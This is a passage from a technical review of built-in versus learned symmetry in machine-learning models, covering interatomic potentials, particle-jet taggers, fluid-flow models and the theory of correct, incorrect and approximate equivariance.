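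Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a network called PET on large collections of materials. PET runs a standard transformer over the links between each atom and its neighbours. It has no built-in rotational symmetry, but it keeps the symmetries under shifts and reordering. To explain this choice, they estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry, assuming that the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 ångström:

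- Shifts: in a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide, there are 100 positions along each axis, or a million copies. The network would still fail at coordinates outside the training range.
- Reordering: 30 neighbours have 30! possible orders, about 3 × 10³².
- Rotations: an atom 4 ångströms from the centre can move over a sphere with an area of about 200 square ångströms, which gives 20,000 copies.
- Inversion through a point: two copies.

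The figure for rotations is probably too low. It counts the positions of one atom but omits rotations about the line through that atom, which move the other neighbours. Including them multiplies the count by about 250, to five million. The number of copies therefore does not explain why networks can learn rotations more easily than shifts. A better explanation is that rotations form a bounded set, so training can cover all of them, whereas a shift can always be larger than any in the training data. Large datasets also contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, which reduces the need for added copies.

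With enough data, PET was about as accurate as the best equivariant networks and ran quickly, although unconstrained networks often needed more passes through the data when trained from scratch. In the review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) report that the efficiency gains from equivariance often disappear when researchers account for the weights it adds. They think the case for built-in equivariance is stronger when data are scarce.

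In *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) likewise found that potentials derived from physics and those borrowed from other areas of machine learning are often similarly accurate. On Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard for predicting which crystals are stable, they found that networks with three to five layers are nearly as accurate as deeper ones. They argue that most designs can represent the same interactions, and that the training data ultimately determine a potential's quality.

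### How exact the learned symmetry is

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured how far PET departs from exact symmetry. They rotated each structure, turned the predictions back to the original orientation, and calculated their spread. The median ratio of this spread to the model's ordinary error was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stress (the internal forces that stretch or shear a material).

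These ratios help explain how an inexact model can match an exact one. As in Elesedy and Zaidi's analysis, the total squared error is the sum of the squared error from broken symmetry and the squared remaining error. At a ratio of 31%, broken symmetry accounts for about 10% of the squared error, so removing it would lower the force error by only about 5%. For energies, the improvement would be about 0.5%.

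Domina and colleagues also recorded when the symmetry appeared during training, which took 2,000 passes through the data. For roughly the first 20 passes, every output behaved mostly like a scalar, so the three numbers for a force hardly changed when the atoms rotated. The force outputs then fairly suddenly began to rotate as vectors. The part of the stress that depends on direction appeared only after about 200 passes.

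The network's internal features remain a mixture of scalars, vectors and more complex types, and the last layers select those needed for each output. Domina and colleagues could therefore make the predictions more symmetric after training by adjusting only the final weights.

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained potentials on 14 properties that the true energy must have. For the rotation test, they turned a cluster of 13 atoms in eight random ways. They measured the average change in energy, d_E, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and the average mismatch in the forces, d_F, in meV per ångström. The score is

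S = exp(−(d_E + d_F)).

A total deviation of 0.02 gives a score of 0.98, and a deviation of 1 gives 0.37. Most families with built-in rotational symmetry, including MACE, GRACE and NequIP, scored above 0.98. Three unconstrained families, PET, Orb and AllScAIP, scored 0.000.

A potential can score 0.000 on rotations even if orientation contributes little to its total error. Each published score is an average over ten chemical elements, so an average below 0.0005 means that no element scored above 0.005, and the total deviation was at least 5.3 for every element. A deviation of 5.3 that came entirely from the energy would be 5.3 meV for the whole cluster, or 0.4 meV per atom. In the zirconia tests described below, the most accurate potential had an error of 6 meV per atom before any further training. The score does not show whether orientation contributes little to a particular model's error,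 because deviations of 10 and 1,000 both round to 0.000.

Equivariant designs can also fail the test. Two versions of EquiformerV2 scored 0.02 and 0.05, probably because the network carries out some nonlinear steps on a finite grid of directions, which makes it only approximately equivariant to rotations. Passing the test does not guarantee accuracy. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the force between two atoms, scored 1.000 on rotations but describes real materials poorly.

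Bigi and colleagues recommend simple corrections for tasks where small deviations could accumulate. In a long simulation, the program can rotate the atoms randomly before each step, so that the errors do not always push in the same direction. For single calculations, it can average its predictions over many rotations, which takes more computation.

Predicting forces directly, instead of deriving them from an energy, makes a network two to three times faster but can cause a more serious problem, because the predicted forces may not conserve energy. Hänseroth and Dreßler cite simulations with direct-force versions of Orb in which the total energy drifted steadily. In their own test of whether forces match changes in energy, the direct version of Orb-v3 scored 0.21, compared with 0.82 for a version with the same main network that derives forces from the energy.

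### When equivariant features stop too early

Equivariant networks describe the directions of an atom's neighbours with features of increasing angular order. Order 1 records whether the neighbours lie mostly to one side, order 2 whether they spread out along an axis, and higher orders record finer detail. In a simple implementation, the computation required grows with the sixth power of the highest order. Designers therefore usually stop at order 4 or lower and multiply these features together when they need higher orders.

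This shortcut can fail for highly symmetric arrangements. Suppose an atom has six equally distant neighbours: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Their directions cancel, so the order-1 feature is zero. The three axes are equivalent, so the order-2 feature is also zero. The order-3 feature is zero as well, and the first nonzero directional feature has order 4. A network that stops at order 3 has only zero-valued directional features to multiply, so it cannot represent how the arrangement is oriented.

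In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) tested MACE on slightly distorted gold crystals, where each atom's surroundings nearly have this symmetry. They trained it on one 64-atom crystal to predict quantities that determine the electrons' energies, with components up to order 6, and tested it on 99 others. MACE generalised well on components up to its highest order. It could also fit some higher-order components by multiplying lower-order features, but on new crystals those predictions were often no better than predicting zero.

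Versions of MACE with all the necessary orders did generalise, so the problem came from cutting off the orders too low, not from equivariance itself. PET avoids this limit because its features have no fixed order. Abbott and colleagues found that PET matched or improved on existing models for several other properties, such as molecular dipoles and electron densities, and needed less computation to make predictions.

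### Structures unlike the training data

Built-in rotational symmetry does not determine the energy of a new arrangement of atoms, because the new arrangement is not a rotated copy of one seen in training. Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026) tested 26 pretrained potentials on zirconium dioxide (zirconia) in *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. The structures included bulk crystals, flat slabs, small particles, narrow necks between two grains, and wires about one atom thick. The usual pretraining datasets contain mostly bulk crystals.

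The potentials were generally less accurate on structures in which atoms had fewer neighbours, and the force errors were largest in the necks. Orb-v3 had the lowest average errors, at 6 meV per atom for energies and 197 meV per ångström for forces. The averages over all the potentials were about 20 and 400. (Zanineli and colleagues first removed constant energy offsets for each element, which differ between training datasets.)

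The ranking changed for surface energy, the energy needed to create a new surface. The table shows the average error over 11 surfaces for MACE, which is equivariant, and Orb-v3, which is not.

| Training | MACE | Orb-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 16.1% | 65.6% |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning on zirconia | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Zirconia only | 3.3% | 1.4% |

The type of architecture therefore does not predict which potential transfers better. MACE was far more accurate on surfaces after pretraining alone, but Orb was better when both were trained only on zirconia. The first row does not isolate the effect of symmetry, because the two models were pretrained on different data and this version of Orb predicts forces directly. The other two rows only partly test extrapolation, because the zirconia training data included some of the test surfaces or similar ones.

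The choice of training structures had a clearer effect. Fine-tuning on one kind of structure often made a potential worse on the others, while fine-tuning on a mixture reduced the differences in performance between them. Creed and colleagues' explanation is that these potentials mostly compute energies from each atom's surroundings, so transfer depends on whether the training data covered enough different surroundings, even if the overall structure is new. Earlier potentials trained mainly on atoms near their resting positions underestimated how steeply energy rises when a material is distorted. Adding distorted structures to the training data corrected this.

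Hänseroth and Dreßler show that an equivariant potential can extrapolate badly. They fine-tuned a small version of MACE in three ways on molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms, and all three resulting versions kept exact rotational symmetry. The version in which all weights could change freely had the lowest error on held-out data of the same kind, at 55 meV per ångström, against 60 and 151 for the other two. They then used each version to simulate a crystal of sulfur rings, which the fine-tuning data did not contain, at a target temperature of 300 kelvin. With the freely tuned version, the simulation heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and broke down at step 140. The other two versions completed all 10,000 steps.

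A fairer comparison of architectures would be to train an equivariant potential and an unconstrained one on the same data and test both on unfamiliar structures. Kreiman and colleagues' test on unfamiliar chemical compositions comes closest to this.

### Particle jets

When protons collide at high energy, they produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. Physicists train classifiers, known as taggers, to identify the particle that started each jet. The relevant symmetry is Lorentz symmetry, which covers rotations and boosts (changes in the observer's speed).

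Boosts change the energies and momenta of particles but not their combined mass. In units where the speed of light is 1, the mass m of a pair satisfies

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²,

where E is energy and p is momentum. Suppose a particle at rest decays into two massless particles with energies of 40 each, moving in opposite directions. Their momenta cancel, so m = 80. To an observer moving along the same line, the energies might be 80 and 20, and the momenta 80 and −20. Then m² = 100² − 60² = 6,400, and m is still 80. In gigaelectronvolts, this is about the mass of the W boson, which a top quark produces when it decays. A tagger that can compute such masses therefore has a good clue for recognising top quarks at any speed.

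Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, compared a plain transformer with several networks that use Lorentz symmetry. Because the beam and detector break the symmetry, the equivariant networks could also learn departures from it. The researchers trained networks of up to five sizes on three simulated datasets, each with around 100 million training jets. They then fitted scaling laws to estimate the loss each design would approach as it grew.

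| Task | Main information | Plain transformer | L-GATr-slim (equivariant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising top quarks | Energies and momenta only | 0.2335 | 0.2196 |
| Sorting jets into ten classes | Momenta, particle types and track positions | 0.4030 | 0.3706 |
| Identifying the type of quark | Mostly track positions | 0.4203 | 0.4198 |

The equivariant network did clearly better on the first two tasks, where the geometry of the momenta matters. On the third, the best clue is that some particles travel a short distance before they decay, so their tracks start away from the collision point. The networks received these distances as ordinary numbers, and Lorentz symmetry hardly helped.

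Favaro and colleagues also used better software to cut the training time of L-GATr, an earlier and more elaborate equivariant transformer, from 166 hours to 57 on the ten-class task. L-GATr-slim took 16 hours and reached 86.6% accuracy, while the plain transformer took nine hours and reached 85.5%. These results weaken Joshi's argument from speed but don't refute it, because the plain transformer, unlike the equivariant ones, could use faster, less precise arithmetic without losing accuracy. It was also the better choice when an ordinary processor had to handle each jet within a millisecond.

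Pretraining can replace much of the benefit of built-in symmetry. Favaro and colleagues list results for L-GATr-slim and ParT on an older benchmark for recognising top quarks. ParT is a transformer that is not fully equivariant but takes the masses of particle pairs as input. Both models have about two million weights. Each figure is the number of ordinary jets the tagger correctly rejects for each one it wrongly accepts, when it is set to keep 30% of the top-quark jets.

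| Training | ParT | L-GATr-slim |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million benchmark jets | 1,602 ± 81 | 2,264 ± 93 |
| Pretraining on 100 million jets, then the benchmark | 2,766 ± 130 | 2,927 ± 70 |

Without pretraining, L-GATr-slim rejected 41% more jets than ParT. With pretraining, its lead fell to 6%, which is within the uncertainty. Both networks improved, so a network can benefit from both built-in symmetry and pretraining. With 48 million weights, L-GATr-slim scored 3,062. The highest score, 3,486, came from a network without Lorentz symmetry that had 423 million weights and trained on about a billion jets.

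In *Explicit or Implicit?*, Bresó-Pla, Greif and colleagues (2026) compared L-GATr, trained from scratch, with OmniLearn, a network without Lorentz symmetry that was pretrained on 100 million jets. The tasks required detecting very small differences between two sets of collisions. The two networks performed about equally well at correcting data for distortions caused by a detector, although L-GATr's results varied so much between training runs that the researchers used its best ones for the comparison. In searching for rare signs of new particles, the two were equal within the uncertainty, and both were much better than an OmniLearn network without pretraining. L-GATr networks with a tenth as many weights did markedly worse, so size still mattered despite the built-in symmetry.

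OmniLearn did better than L-GATr on the remaining task, which used simulated collisions between electrons and protons. Classifiers were scored by the probability that they rank a random example from one set above a random example from the other, where guessing gives 0.5. OmniLearn scored 0.5695 and L-GATr 0.5630. The OmniLearn network scored 0.5691 without pretraining, so most of its advantage came from its architecture. Bresó-Pla and colleagues suggest that OmniLearn did better because it treats neighbouring particles specially, which L-GATr does not.

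This task also comes closest, among these comparisons, to testing transfer, because OmniLearn's pretraining used only collisions between protons. That pretraining took about 25 times as much computation as training L-GATr, but physicists who download the finished weights do not have to repeat it.

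## What happens when the built-in symmetry is wrong or only approximate?

Physicists know Lorentz symmetry well enough to build it into a jet tagger and let the network learn where the detector breaks it. In many other fields, the designer has to guess which symmetries hold. If the guess is wrong, the network applies an answer that is correct for one input to other inputs where it is wrong, and more data cannot prevent this.

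### The smallest possible error

A digit classifier that is invariant to 180° rotation must give 6s and 9s the same label. Its error rate is therefore at least the share of images showing the less common of the two digits. That minimum is 10% if all ten digits are equally common, and 5% if 15% of the images are 6s and 5% are 9s.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, extend this calculation to any group. On each orbit, an invariant classifier does best by choosing the most common label, so the floor is the total probability of all the other labels. If the output is a number, the best choice is the mean of the target over the orbit, and the floor on the squared error is the target's variance there. For example, take a network that must treat x and −x alike and a target f(x) = x. If 2 and −2 are equally common, the best answer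 for both is 0, with a squared error of 4. If 2 is three times as common, the best answer is 1, with an error of 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 9 = 3. (Exact periodicity fails on the growing wave for the same reason.)

For an equivariant network, we first undo the input's rotation on each correct output, then take the variance of the results. Suppose an object appears equally often in four orientations, and gravity always pulls it down with a force of 1. Once rotated back, the correct forces point in four directions and average to zero. If an equivariant network receives only the object's shape, its best prediction is therefore zero force.

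Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that is invariant under quarter-turns and reflections. On printed digits, the invariant network was right 92.5% of the time, against 96.6% for the ordinary one, and it recognised only 63.1% of the 6s. Its overall accuracy was slightly above the theoretical maximum of 90%, probably because that maximum assumes a 6 is exactly an upside-down 9, which is not true in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the largest loss was on 2s (91.8% against 98.6%), because a vertical flip makes a 2 look like a 5, which a designer who checked only half-turns would have missed.

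### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Let x be an input that occurs in the data and g a transformation in the network's group. Wang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- Correct equivariance: gx also occurs, and the target satisfies f(gx) = g f(x).
- Incorrect equivariance: gx also occurs, but f(gx) differs from g f(x).
- Extrinsic equivariance: gx never occurs.

Suppose a digit classifier is built to give the same label when an image is rotated by a half-turn. This equivariance is correct for 0, which still reads as 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, because upside-down 4s are not in the data. Only incorrect equivariance forces a sufficiently flexible network to make errors. Extrapolation usually involves extrinsic equivariance. If all training photographs are upright, for example, the data contain no evidence about whether the symmetry holds for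 rotated ones, so the designer has to know this from another source.

Extrinsic equivariance can also make a task harder on familiar data. For example, if one class contains (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) and the other contains (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1), the sign of the third coordinate separates them. A linear classifier that is invariant under flipping that sign cannot use the third coordinate, and no straight line separates the classes in the other two coordinates.

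In a simulated robot task, Wang and colleagues used a policy with mirror symmetry built in. The robot had to push one object to the left and another to the right, and only slightly different shades of grey distinguished the two sides. The mirror-symmetric policy succeeded 71.5% of the time and an ordinary network 99.5%. The symmetric policy could in principle have learned to tell the shades apart, but the ordinary network did not need to.

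*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) classifies the case of 6 and 9 differently. It treats them as distinct shapes that look similar, so invariance discards a useful clue without contradicting any label. This fits handwriting better, since the invariant network still recognised 93.7% of the 6s.

### A wrong group of the same size

A false symmetry could still help if any restriction as strong as a true symmetry reduced overfitting. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested this on a small artificial task. The inputs are points on a ring, and their labels alternate around it so that turning the ring by 1/n of a circle leaves every label unchanged. The model with the correct symmetry runs a small network on n copies of each point, rotated in steps of 1/n of a circle, and averages the outputs. A control model does the same with steps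 0.7 times as large, which means 21 degrees instead of 30 when n = 12.

Adly measured how many training examples each model needed to reach 80% accuracy. With n = 12, the model with the correct group built in needed 400 and an unconstrained network needed 6,400. The control had a wrong group built in, and the best estimate is that each doubling of n made it about 1.7 times worse relative to the unconstrained network. The 95% interval for this trend includes zero, so the finding that a wrong group is worse than no constraint is only tentative. The evidence that a wrong group is worse than the right one is firmer.

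The control's turns also do not strictly form a group, because twelve steps of 21 degrees add up to 252 degrees, not a full circle. The control is therefore not exactly invariant under any of its turns. Averaging over them mainly blurs the petals, leaving a twelve-petal wave at about a tenth of its original strength.

Adly also tested augmentation. A network that trained on all n copies but received only one at test time never reached 80% accuracy when n was 4 or more. When Adly also averaged the network's outputs over the orbit at test time, the network matched the equivariant model exactly, including in accuracy after every pass through the data. They match because the two models then carry out the same computation. This match would not extend to networks whose inner layers are equivariant.

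The failure without averaging is also only weak evidence against ordinary augmentation, because Adly's training loss required only the average over the copies to be right, whereas ordinary augmentation requires a correct answer for each copy.

### When every car faces the wind

Building in a true symmetry can also lower accuracy if the dataset doesn't reflect it. The equations of fluid flow have no preferred direction, so if a car and the wind rotate together, the whole flow rotates with them. But in ShapeNet-Car, a dataset of 889 simulated cars, every car faces the same way. An unconstrained network can learn that the wind always comes along one axis. An equivariant network cannot use that axis and has to identify the front of the car from its shape.

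Rygiel, Suk and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in the Wild*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They compared AB-UPT, an unconstrained transformer for fluid flow, with AB-GATr, their equivariant version of it. The table shows the percentage error in pressure when they rotated the test cars randomly by up to the given angle. A model that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 100%.

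| Model and training rotations | Aligned | Up to 30° | Up to 60° | Up to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, none | 5.30 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 103 |
| AB-UPT, up to 30° | 5.77 | 5.82 | 122 | 963 |
| AB-UPT, up to 90° | 6.20 | 6.21 | 6.21 | 9.44 |
| AB-UPT, up to 180° | 6.23 | 6.23 | 6.22 | 6.22 |
| AB-GATr, none | 6.31 | 6.31 | 6.31 | 6.31 |

The unconstrained model is the most accurate on aligned cars, but rotating the cars by up to 5 degrees triples its error to 16.5%. Full augmentation removes this sensitivity to rotation, but lowers accuracy on aligned cars about as much as equivariance does. Its error is slightly lower than AB-GATr's for pressure and slightly higher for velocity (2.4% against 2.2%). With either method, most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from the model no longer being able to use orientation as a clue.

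For blood flow in arteries, equivariance helped even in the original orientation. The table shows errors in velocity, in per cent.

| Dataset | AB-UPT | AB-UPT, rotated test | AB-UPT with augmentation | AB-GATr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 synthetic coronary arteries | 2.02 | 96.7 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 10,660 synthetic brain aneurysms | 25.5 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 10.9 |
| 100 patients' aortic aneurysms | 57.5 | 109 | 46.1 | 39.0 |

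The brain aneurysms already point in all directions, so rotating the test set made little difference. The other two datasets are partly aligned, yet equivariance helped there too, so alignment alone does not predict whether equivariance will help. Rygiel and colleagues found no significant correlation between their measures of alignment or shape variety and the models' errors, though four datasets are too few for a reliable test. AB-GATr also took between two and eleven times as long to train on the arteries.

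Lawrence and colleagues offer a better predictor. They first train a classifier to distinguish original examples from randomly rotated ones. If the data have no preferred orientation, the classifier can do no better than chance (50%). It was right about 98% of the time on the molecules of QM9 and 94% on ModelNet40, a collection of 40 kinds of object, so both datasets are strongly aligned. Yet equivariance halved the error on one molecular property in QM9, the size of the dipole moment, and lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 from 78.1% to 60.1%.

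In a further test, orientation alone was a useful clue to the answer on ModelNet40 but almost useless on QM9. Rotating the ModelNet40 test objects reduced the unconstrained network's accuracy to 16.9%.

Alignment also undermines averaging at test time, because Elesedy and Zaidi's guarantee requires all orientations to be equally common. Lawrence and colleagues show how badly averaging can fail when they are not. For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.99. The true function depends only on the first, so it is unchanged by a group that flips the sign of the second. With n examples and noise of variance σ², least squares has an expected error of 2σ²/(n − 3). Averaging the fitted model over the group sets the second weight to zero and raises the error to about 50σ²/(n − 3), because the data determine the sum of the two weights well but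 not each one separately. Fitting the model without the second input gives an error of σ²/(n − 2), which is lower than both.

Training data can already contain the variation that augmentation would add. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) finds that unconstrained models partly learn rotational symmetry from turbulent flow, because its eddies point in many directions. The effect is stronger with more data and when the flow is more similar in all directions.

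### Symmetric inputs with asymmetric answers

Exact equivariance can also rule out the right answer. Suppose a transformation g leaves the input unchanged, so gx = x. Then

f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x),

so g must leave the output unchanged too. For example, some crystals have square cells that stretch into rectangles as they cool. A quarter-turn leaves the square unchanged but turns a horizontal rectangle into a vertical one. An equivariant network that receives the square can therefore output neither rectangle, whatever its weights. Physicists call such a loss of symmetry symmetry breaking.

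*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) distinguishes two situations. In the first, the input lacks information, such as a weak external field that determines the direction, and the gradient of the loss can indicate what kind of extra input would break the symmetry. In the second, all the less symmetric outputs are equally valid, and the network only has to produce one of them.

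Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, add an object that breaks the symmetry. For the square, this could be a line along one of its two directions. The network is equivariant in the square and the line together, so each line selects one rectangle, and rotating the line rotates the rectangle. According to *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025), such models keep the generalisation benefits of equivariance if they are jointly equivariant in this way.

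This remedy keeps the guarantee for the whole orbit if someone supplies the right extra object in each new situation. An arrow for gravity would remove the error floor in the earlier example. An arrow for the wind would give an equivariant network the wind's direction, however the car and the wind are turned together. It would not determine the flow in a crosswind, because turning the car alone is not a symmetry of the problem.

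### Relaxing the constraint

If the symmetry is only approximate, or nobody knows what breaks it, designers can let the network depart from it. Let δ be the largest difference between f(gx) and g f(x) for the network, and ε the same for the target. If the group preserves lengths, then

error at gx ≤ error at x + δ + ε.

If the true function departs from the symmetry by at most ε, the mismatch adds at most ε to the error of an exactly equivariant network, because the network's own departure from the symmetry, δ, is zero. A relaxed network keeps a weaker form of this guarantee only if δ has a known limit outside the training data. Data augmentation and penalties on asymmetry do not provide that limit.

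Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, build each layer from an equivariant part plus γ times an unrestricted part. They prove a limit on δ for every input. In the simplest case it is

δ ≤ 2γL(M + γ)ᴸ⁻¹ ‖x‖,

where L is the number of layers, M limits how much each part of a layer can stretch distances, and ‖x‖ is the size of the input. With four layers, M = 1 and γ = 0.01, the limit is about 8% of the input's size. With M = 2 it is 65%, too loose to be much use. Rotation does not change ‖x‖, so the limit is the same at unfamiliar orientations, but it grows for larger inputs.

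In this method, γ, the weight on the unrestricted part of the network, starts at 1, and training pushes it towards zero with increasing strength for as long as it stays positive. The network can therefore use asymmetric solutions early in training. If the designer then removes the unrestricted part, the final network is exactly equivariant and keeps the full guarantee. On simulated interacting particles, such a network trained on 5,000 examples matched a normally trained equivariant network that used 9,000.

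Exact symmetry was too strict for recordings of a person running. The exactly equivariant network had an error of 0.353, with or without the new training method, while a version that kept some asymmetry reached 0.238. Runners stay upright and gravity pulls them down, so their motion probably does have a preferred direction. The comparison does not show how much accuracy the relaxed network would lose on tilted recordings.

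*Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the symmetry in a way that also works for pretrained networks. In each layer it modifies, the method removes the combinations of weights whose outputs change fastest under the transformation, and a cutoff sets how many remain. For shifts, this amounts to blurring, since coarse patterns change little when an image moves slightly.

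A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.7% to 82.3% on the original images and from 72.7% to 77.6% on images rotated by up to 60 degrees. A canonicalisation method reached 75.9% on the rotated images but only 76.5% on the originals. The relaxed model also predicted where pedestrians would walk with a lower average error than an exactly equivariant model in all five scenes. Rahman and colleagues also prove a limit on how far each layer can depart from symmetry. The proof uses an approximation that is accurate for small transformations, so the limit may not be informative for a half-turn.

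### Finding the symmetry in the data

A designer who does not know the symmetry can try to discover it. Lawrence and colleagues review methods that learn which transformations leave the distribution of the data unchanged, or which augmentations suit the task. These methods rely on evidence from inside the training distribution. On the aligned cars, a search for transformations that preserve the distribution would reject rotations, although the flow equations are symmetric under all of them.

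Asymmetry in a trained network does not prove that the symmetry is false. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) shows that a small model can sometimes reach a lower loss by breaking a true symmetry. Suppose the three components of a vector are equally useful but the model has room for only two numbers. A rotation-symmetric model has to keep all three components or none, while an unconstrained one can keep two.

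If a method does discover a group, the network can have it built in exactly, but the guarantee depends on the method having inferred the right group. Composing small transformations into large ones, as Dinh and Deny's operators do, can produce a false symmetry. A 6 tilted by 10 degrees is still a 6, so a method given only slightly tilted digits could infer that rotation never changes the label, even though eighteen such tilts turn the 6 into a 9.
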